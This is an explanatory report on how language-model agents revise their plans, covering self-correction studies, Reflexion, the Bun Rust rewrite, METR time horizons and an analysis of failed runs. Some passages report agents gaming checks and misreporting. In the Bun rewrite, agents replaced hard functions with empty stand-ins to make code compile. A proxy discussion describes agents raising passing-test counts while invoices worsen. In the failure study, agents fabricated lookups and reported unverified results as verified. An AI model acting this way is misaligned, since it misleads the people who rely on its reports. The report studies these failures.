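# AI agents that revise their own plans: reflection, feedback and working with people

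## How a language-model agent works and where it can change course

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to take in text and produce more of it. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent takes an action, such as opening a file, searching the web or running a command, and then uses the result to decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person after each reply, an agent takes many actions before anyone checks its work. Anyone who hands over a long job therefore has to ask whether the agent is still doing what they meant after several hundred adjustments.

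Agents of late 2026 can stay on one job across millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), as Anthropic reports of its model Claude Fable 5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that agents' skill at work relevant to AI research is rising rapidly. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

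### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A person types a request. The software around the model combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions and a description of the folder it is working in, then sends everything to the model. The model returns either a message for the person or a request for a tool call, such as "run the tests". The model cannot run anything itself, so the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the longer text back. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool request. That message may report finished work or ask a question.

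Engineers call the software surrounding the model the harness. It executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It also lists as an open problem how much of an agent's ability to sustain long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. Models may be coming to depend less on the harness. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper harness to play the video game Pokémon, while Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots.

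The context is all the text the model reads at a given step: instructions, messages, its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. Codex keeps every request stateless, so the server retains no conversation between calls and the harness resends the history each time. Codex also gives each item in the context a role, and system and developer messages take priority over the user's. If the user changes the agent's permissions during a run, the harness appends a new message and leaves the old one in place, so the run depends on the model following the later one.

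Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the loop in mathematical form. At step *t* the context is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* an action. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action, given that history. ReAct adds one more kind of action, the thought, which is a piece of reasoning in ordinary language. A thought changes nothing outside and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), with âₜ standing for the thought. An agent of this kind can change direction because an observation arrived or because the model wrote a thought that altered what came next, and much of the research on self-revision turns on how differently those two perform.

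The formula does not explicitly show the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns text into output. In the agents described here, the weights stay the same throughout a run. An agent that "learns" from an error message at step 40 does so only in the sense that the message is now in its context. If the message and anything the model wrote about it are deleted, the agent loses what it learned.

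Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, counting both input and output. Quality can decline well before that limit. In the usual design of language models, every token can affect every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, and doubling the length of the context quadruples the number of pairs to track. Anthropic's guide describes a gradual loss of precision, with recall of details getting worse as the text grows. Harnesses keep the context short by having the agent keep notes in files, by giving parts of the job to sub-agents that return only a short digest, and by compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps and their results in one run, can therefore be far longer than what the model processes in one call.

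### Where the loop came from

Researchers developed the practice of feeding results back into a language model's plan in 2022, first in robotics. Earlier systems had a model write a list of steps and assumed that each would succeed. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) instead gave the model text reports on whether each action had worked and which objects were present. In 120 trials in an office kitchen, the success rate was 30.8% for a planner without these reports and 60.4% for one with both kinds. The gap was widest when the experimenters deliberately made actions fail, and the planner without reports then failed every trial in two of the three groups of tasks. People could also change the goal partway through or type "please stop". However, the model sometimes ignored its feedback and proposed using objects that were not there. ReAct followed three months later and added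 free-form thoughts between actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, its best prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. The reason for that gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed it to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and found that even swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. Codex still alternates between thought and action, with each run consisting of reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

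### One run, step by step

Suppose a shop uses a small program to turn orders into invoices, and the program crashes on some of them. The owner tells an agent to fix the crash without changing the public interface, which is the set of functions, with their inputs and outputs, that other programs rely on. Here the shop's website calls a single function, and the website would break if that function started requiring an extra input. The agent could change course at several points during this task.

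1. Before it acts. The request leaves open which orders crash. The agent can ask, or it can look for itself.
2. After it drafts a plan. Codex has a tool for recording and updating one. On review, the agent may notice that nothing in the plan checks the interface, and add a step.
3. After it reads the code. It began with the theory that dates were to blame, but the date handling turns out to be sound.
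4. After it runs the tests. The error message points to orders without a postal code, and the rest of the plan changes to suit.
5. Before it edits. The quickest repair would make the postal code a required input. The owner's second sentence rules that out, so the agent looks for a repair inside the function.
6. When the harness asks for permission. The agent wants to install a new software package and the owner refuses. It needs another route, and it has also found out something about what the owner will accept.
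7. After it runs the tests again. The crash has gone, but a delivery charge is now wrong. The agent can adjust its edit or undo it and start afresh.
8. When the owner interrupts. "Overseas orders often have no postal code. Leave the line blank."
9. When the context fills up. The harness swaps the history for a summary. If the summary drops the sentence about the interface, the agent may change course without anyone having chosen it.
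10. Before it reports. The agent can compare the finished code with the original request, and go back to work if the two don't match.
11. After the job. It can save a note about postal codes for the next agent that opens this program.

In each of these cases, the text in the context changes, and the same weights then produce a different next step. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for an ordinary repair, in which the agent reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a formatting problem and runs them once more.

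### Three time scales

Some of these adjustments happen within one answer. The model drafts a plan or code, examines it and rewrites it before any tool has run, so the revision can use only what was already in the context and the weights. The review of the plan in the invoice job is an example.

Most other changes of plan happen within one run. The task stays the same, but the agent replaces its remaining steps because, for example, a test fails, a file contains something unexpected or the owner sends a message.

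Each run starts with a new context, so an agent can carry an adjustment from one run to the next only if it is stored. The note about postal codes works if the next harness loads it or the next agent finds it. The best-known early version is Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes down what went wrong and reads that text before its next attempt.

Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction based on where a system keeps its history, and they link each place to a typical failure. An agent whose whole history fits in one context fails by using that history poorly. An agent whose history outgrows its context loses information when the harness cuts or condenses it. Memories kept across tasks go stale or interfere with one another. An agent can have all of these problems at once, so fixing one may not help with the others.

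Here, "real time" means that the agent changes course while the work is under way, without anyone retraining the model. The change need not be immediate, so an agent that rewrites its plan four hours into a six-hour job has adapted in real time. Training a new model on a month of collected complaints does not count. Saved notes are an intermediate case, because an agent writes them in one run and uses them in another, but the model's weights stay the same. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "real-time adaptation" only for feedback that people give during a task, as opposed to settings they choose beforehand or verdicts they deliver afterwards.

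### Four sources of feedback

An agent can get a reason to change course from the model itself, from the environment, from other models or from people. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) uses much the same four groups, but they overlap. For example, it classifies ReAct as internal feedback even though ReAct's thoughts respond to search results and game states.

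A model can always review its own work without outside equipment. But the same weights produce both the work and the review, so whatever led the model to overlook missing postal codes may lead it to overlook them again. The environment supplies facts the model did not have, through test results, error messages and web pages. This feedback can be wrong if the instrument is inaccurate. In *Inner Monologue*, when the success detector wrongly reported failure, the robots repeated actions that had worked.

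A second model can review the new code and flag problems in it. Liu and colleagues note that groups of models sometimes converge on a wrong answer, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than a passing test is that the code is correct.

People can provide things the agent can't find in any file. Zou and colleagues list passwords, constraints, expert knowledge and clarification of ambiguities, along with the authority to override or halt the agent. They also sort human feedback by form, and some forms are more informative than others. The shop owner can give a low rating in a second, but the agent learns little from it about what to fix. Correcting the faulty line takes more effort but leaves much less doubt about what was wrong. The owner can also give guidance, as with the remark about overseas orders, or the agent can infer a preference from the owner's behavior, though it may infer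 the wrong one. Human attention is the scarcest of the four sources. Liu and colleagues judge that relying on people alone is often impractical because constant monitoring takes experts and time.

### Instruction and intent

The instruction is what the owner typed, while the intent is everything the owner wants, including requirements that seemed too obvious to type, such as correct invoice totals, intact tests and a bill for every customer. An agent could satisfy both typed sentences by making the program skip any order that causes an error. This would stop the crash and leave the interface unchanged, but some customers would never receive an invoice.

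The loop can move an agent toward such a result while its measured performance improves. For example, an agent might keep an edit whenever more tests pass. The number of passing tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, and the agent judges edits by nothing else. Each round helps as long as the edits that pass more tests also improve the invoices. But the count can keep rising while the invoices get worse, and nothing in the agent's context will show it. A more capable agent still has this problem, because it is also better at finding ways to raise the count that the test's author never thought of. The agent needs evidence about the invoices themselves, which could come from a better test, a question to the owner, or the owner reading one.

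Strong models do have trouble here. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. In METR's tests that November, models were weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An agent writing code can find mistakes by running the tests that come with it, but an agent proposing a new evaluation has no such test and must decide for itself what would count as good.

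## Rechecking an answer without new information

The easiest way for an agent to revise its work is to reread it, as the invoice agent did when it noticed that nothing in its plan checked the public interface. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no new information from outside.

### Answer, critique, revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a procedure in which one model does every step, with a different prompt for each.

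1. The model writes a first answer, y₀, to the question x.
2. It reads x and its latest answer, yₜ, and writes feedback. The prompt contains examples of specific feedback, such as a suggestion to replace a slow loop with a formula.
3. A stopping rule ends the loop after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback asks for no more changes. The rule can also use a score that the model gives its own draft, though such scores can mislead.
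4. Otherwise the model writes yₜ₊₁, using the question and all the earlier drafts and feedback, and returns to step 2.

Having the GPT models of 2023 critique and revise their own answers for up to four rounds raised scores on seven tasks by about 20 percentage points on average. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. But GPT-4's score in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. A chain of reasoning can look consistent and still contain a wrong step, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math answers was "everything looks good". The gain in mathematics grew to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

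When a model decides when to stop revising, it relies on the same judgment it uses to critique its answer. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, review their answers to medical questions up to ten times, stopping early if the model judged its answer satisfactory. GPT-4o accepted its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each of three sets. Reviewing raised its accuracy from 87.8% to 88.8% on US licensing questions and lowered it from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts. Further rounds brought no steady improvement.

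Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some early successes in self-correction depended on outside help. Several experiments, including those on Reflexion, had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answer to guide it, GPT-3.5 slipped to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often looked relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may have pushed it toward one of them.

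Some comparisons also put the first answer at a disadvantage. Self-Refine reported a large gain on a task that required a text using 20 to 30 given words, but its first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, first attempts covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction reduced coverage to 75.1%. A fair comparison also has to count calls to the model, because a revised answer takes several. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated one another reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

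Newer models have long since replaced the ones in those experiments, but the 2023 results still show why a score that rises after revision is weak evidence by itself.

### When repairs outweigh damage

A review can keep a right answer, spoil a right answer, repair a wrong answer or leave a wrong answer wrong. The harm rate, *h*, is the share of initially right answers that the review spoils. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that it repairs. If the initial accuracy is *a*, the review repairs (1 − *a*) × *r* of all answers and spoils *a* × *h* of them, so

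change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

Suppose a model that rechecks its answers corrects 35% of the wrong ones (the recovery rate, *r*) and spoils 5% of the right ones (the harm rate, *h*). If its initial accuracy is 60%, it gains 0.40 × 0.35, or 14 points, and loses 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points, for a net gain of 11. If its initial accuracy is 95%, it gains 1.75 points and loses 4.75, for a net loss of 3. The break-even accuracy is *a* = *r* / (*r* + *h*), which here is 87.5%. Above that, rechecking lowers accuracy even though the recovery rate is seven times the harm rate, because there are so many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. For rechecking to help at 95% initial accuracy, with the same recovery rate, the harm rate would have to be below about 1.8%.

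Llama-3.1-70B came very close to this example on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It started at 89.3% accuracy, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers, changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and ended 1.1 percentage points lower. These figures come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tracked these changes in 29 models with publicly downloadable weights. On BoolQ, 20 of the 28 models tested became less accurate when they revised. Fewer lost accuracy on GSM8K (10 of 28) and on Corr2Cause (9 of 26), which tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

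Rechecking can raise overall accuracy while still spoiling many correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K by repairing 381 answers, but it also spoiled 44 of the 230 it had got right, or 19.1%. It had started at only 17.4%, on problems where GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023, so some of the gain may reflect a weak first pass, as with the Self-Refine prompt. Zhang gave 11 models five different review prompts for the same initial BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell with all five. The loss was smallest with a neutral prompt. Prompts that pushed harder for a change led to more additional spoiled answers than additional repaired ones.

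One remedy is to revise only some answers. A gate is a small program that decides whether to run the review, based on signs such as the model's confidence and whether the first answer has the expected format. It helps when review corrects some answers and makes others wrong on the same task, and the first answer contains some clue to which will happen. Uncertainty alone may not be enough, since a model can be unsure of an answer and still fail to improve it.

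Gating should be compared with two simple policies, keeping every first answer and accepting every revision. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with a gate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored only 0.6 points higher than accepting every revision. Revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on Corr2Cause from 56.1% to 83.7%, but its gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every gate was tested on data separate from the data used to choose it. Building a gate also requires questions with known answers, which someone giving an agent an unusual task may not have.

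These figures give a repair and a spoiled answer equal weight. If spoiling an answer does λ times as much harm as a repair does good, the review is worthwhile only when (1 − *a*) × *r* exceeds λ × *a* × *h*. In the example that started at 60%, it stops being worthwhile once λ passes about 4.7. λ could easily be higher than that for an agent that might replace a correct invoice total with a wrong one.

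### People and models given the same task

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people recheck answers better than language models do. About 10 to 15 crowd workers per task and five language models answered the same questions. They then saw each question again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. That answer could be their own, one from another person or model of the same kind, or one passed from a person to a model or the reverse. The tasks were to rate the sentiment of film reviews from 1 to 10, match an answer to a math question with one of four explanations, and reason about the order of events.

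Tao and colleagues compared the tasks by calculating an information gain in bits. For a multiple-choice question, the gain is log₂(*p*₂ / *p*₁), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of runs with the correct answer before and after revision. A rise from 40% to 80% is a gain of one bit. For ratings, the measure uses the ratio of the squared errors. As they acknowledge, this only restates accuracy and error on a common scale, so it is not separate evidence.

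People improved on all three tasks. Their average squared error on film reviews fell by 17.8%, while all five models' errors rose by between 5.1% and 29.2%. People had more room to improve on that task because their first ratings were worse than every model's. The math task allows a closer comparison, since the average person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at almost the same level.

| Math explanations, accuracy | First answer | After revision |
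|---|---|---|
| Average person | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2% | 83.1% |

The main panel uses older models, four from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. The two GPT-5 models appear only in an appendix, which covers five runs of this one task. After revising, both lost a little accuracy and varied more from run to run. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to older models, but the other two tasks were not tested on newer ones.

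Tao and colleagues also compared revised answers with fresh ones that the models wrote without seeing their first attempt. They write that no model did significantly better by revising, but their statistics contain one exception. On the event-ordering task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with fresh answers. The prompt may account for some of the losses on film reviews, because it asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A neutral prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

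The models could partly detect their mistakes. On the math task they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but they often failed to find the right replacement. In a further test, the experimenters told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct one. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed at random among the other three would correct 33% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected only about 17%. For those weaker models, much of the benefit came from keeping answers they had been told were right.

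### Does revision need outside information?

Tao and colleagues conclude from these results that, without outside information, a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own. The first answer came from the question and the model's weights, so putting it in the context adds no fact about the world, and on this view a revised answer is just another sample.

Rechecking an answer can help a language model even without new information, because the model has not already worked out everything that follows from the question. The answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, follows entirely from the problem, so a model that gets it wrong has computed badly or stopped too soon. More computation can make a right answer more likely, just as a person can catch a mistake by adding up a column twice. Tao and colleagues report that people improved under the same conditions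 as the models, including when they revised their own answers. Their experiment is good evidence that those models revised poorly under those prompts, but it does not establish a general limit on revision.

The argument is stronger when a fact is missing. The invoice agent could not learn by rereading that the owner wants a blank line where an overseas order has no postal code. But the ban on changing the public interface is already in its context, so the agent can check its plan against that ban.

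A model could also use the extra computation to write several independent answers and choose the most common one. Rereading is the better use if checking an answer is easier than producing one. The clearest example is satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause.

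Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains on SAT in every model tested. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Reviewing made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all problems. The tests did not include voting or other uses of the same computation. Still, a fresh attempt would on average be right only as often as the first, so resampling alone cannot explain why Mistral's accuracy nearly doubled. The model must have used its draft or reasoned better on the second pass.

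The advantage shrank where answers were harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points. Across the subtasks of another reasoning test, revision tended to help more when answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how checkable the answers were. In the word game Codenames, where a turn can have several good clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

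Long tasks can also make checking hard. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) had two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters audit their work every three steps on tasks that included code repair, financial questions and household planning. Huang examined 100 of the audits and found that 90 were stock phrases reporting no issues. The audits changed the answer in one of 120 runs. *ReFlect* also compares nine ways of checking answers, some of which ran code or used a second model, and reports false-positive rates between 76% and 98%. The abstract defines this rate as the share of wrong answers that the checkers accepted. The appendix counts problems where a checker approved a wrong answer, which would be less damning because the models got roughly four in five problems wrong, so a checker that approved everything would score about 80%. The checkers caught few errors under either definition,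 but the exact rate is uncertain.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training might also teach a model to review its answers better. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started from Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Training it to imitate successful corrections barely helped. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the examples, which differed from those it later made, or it learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, also failed in its ordinary form, because a model can get as much reward on the training problems by giving its best answer first and never changing it as by learning to correct mistakes.

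Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore cannot collect the reward just by improving the first answer. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A repair earns α, a spoiled answer costs α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong earns no bonus.

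After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. The recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the harm rate fell from 30% to about 2%, so the model had mostly learned not to change correct answers. Revision also helped more than voting when both used 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent answers added 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and revising each one added 10.5.

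A model trained with SCoRe revises its answers without outside information, but an answer checker graded every attempt during training. Outside feedback used to update a model's weights can thus improve its later reviews. This is much less certain for work without a clear right answer, since the tests covered only mathematics and code. Training also covered only one round of revision.

Later methods still use reinforcement learning but train the model differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two methods from 2025. S²R separates checking from correcting and trains them in two stages. ReVISE trains a model to verify its own answers but can become unstable during refinement. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a model learns to write code that reproduces a chart, then to improve the code after feedback. Training begins with many different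 revisions of one shared first attempt and later covers the first attempt and the revision together. This training also improved the first attempts.

If training improves a model's first answers, a separate review has fewer errors to fix. Stav and colleagues found that their strongest models, the Gemini Pro versions, gained less than the others, and suggest that one reason may be that such models already correct themselves while they reason. None of these studies measured harm and recovery rates for the leading models of late 2026.

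## Changing the plan after errors, test results and surprises

An agent can learn from a failed test that its code does not behave as the model predicted, which it could not have learned by rereading its work. The agent still has to work out why, and how much of its plan to discard. It can apply what it learned to a fresh attempt or change course during the current one.

### A written lesson before the next attempt

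Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop for fresh attempts.

1. The actor, a language model with tools, attempts the task and produces a trajectory, τₜ.
2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score, rₜ. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
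4. The harness saves this text in a memory that usually holds only the last one to three lessons, so that they fit in the context.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the lessons in view. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

In one text game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2, which had none, and twice tried to use a lamp there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. This was a poor diagnosis, but the reflection also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and succeeded.

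With these reflections, an agent running on GPT-3 solved 130 of 134 household games within 12 attempts, a gain of 22 percentage points over an agent that retried without them. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. On both sets, the model checked its solutions with a few tests it had written itself. Of the solutions that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent more often stopped at a faulty answer on MBPP.

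Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% without the loop and 68% with all of it. With tests but no written reflection, it still solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it had no way to detect when its code was already correct and kept editing. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the drop fits other experiments in which reviewing without outside information made results worse.

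With Reflexion, the agent showed no improvement after four attempts on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and its reflections contained no useful ideas. The method also needs an environment that resets between attempts, but an agent that has already sent a customer the wrong invoice has to continue from there.

### Replanning within a run

To replan during a run, an agent first has to notice that a result differs from what it expected. An error message makes this easy. It is harder when a command succeeds and returns something plausible but wrong, such as an invoice with the wrong delivery charge. The agent will catch that only if it predicted the total or has a test that checks it.

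Next, the agent has to find the cause of the problem. If a test fails after an edit, the fault may be in the edit, in older code, in the test or in the agent's understanding of the task. A useful next action would have a different result depending on which explanation is right. For example, running the same test on the original code shows whether the edit caused the failure.

The agent can then repair what it has, go back to an earlier point or start again. Suppose a repair takes time *r* and works with probability *p*, and starting again takes time *R* and always works. Trying the repair first takes *r* + (1 − *p*) × *R* on average, which is faster than starting again when *r* < *p* × *R*. A ten-minute repair is worth trying before a one-hour restart if it has more than a one-in-six chance of working. An agent with the wrong diagnosis will overestimate *p*, and may try one small repair after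 another. Each failure is a reason to lower its estimate of *p* and look for a different cause.

Going back to an earlier state also has limits, because restoring the agent's files does not undo an email or payment it has already sent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a restored agent may make the same payment twice.

Finally, the agent rewrites its remaining steps. It also has to remove anything else that depended on the mistaken assumption, including entries in its notes. Many revisions are incomplete because the agent misses some of these.

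### Eleven days of compiler errors and failing tests

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an insider's account, since Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model.

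The first full translation did not run. The compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, listed about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents worked through them. One agent fixed a batch, two others looked for faults in the fix, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Once the program ran, the agents moved on to failing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version on the eleventh day, after all of the roughly 60,000 tests had passed on all six platforms. The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

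The agents repaired code, but when the overall method failed, Sumner changed it. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had those commands banned. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had the instructions edited when something went wrong.

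The translation passed every test, but Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then broke, all since fixed. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a Rust check that runs only in test versions of the program, so the released version skipped it. The project also had the advantage of a large test suite, independent of the programming language, that already gave an unusually complete description of what Bun should do.

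### Choosing the next experiment

Research gives an agent less definite feedback than a compiler does, since an experiment can fail for many reasons and a small improvement may be luck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run was limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same eight AI research tasks under the same limits, with at least two experts per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

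They scored each model by how much computing it needed:

compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach a score) / (model's hours to reach the same score).

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experts' computing time to match their results. This does not mean its final results were 2.3 times as good. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

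Newer models also keep improving their work for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could change its plan because of noise. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and seldom dropped an idea partway through unless there was a bug.

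The tasks were easy to score, unlike much research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores, but the result is consistent with METR's finding that models are weaker where success is hard to check.

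### How long a task can be

METR's best-known measure of progress, the time horizon, uses the time people need for a task as a measure of its difficulty. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person takes and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

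Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The agent may need much less time than the person. A 50% horizon means the agent fails about half of its attempts at tasks of that length.

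The trend is more certain than the exact horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the measurements, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

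### Where long runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The runs came from two public collections and six systems in which several agents work together, mostly answering questions with web searches and code. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the full trajectory and recorded where the mistake first appeared, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and what might have caught it.

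In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median mistake came 18% of the way through. The median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Of all 95 mistakes, 40 were bad decisions made with adequate information, 25 were fabrications, such as a lookup the agent had never performed, and 10 were observations that the agent misread or dropped.

In 68 runs, evidence in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

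Wang and colleagues then had the annotator judge which controls could have caught each mistake.

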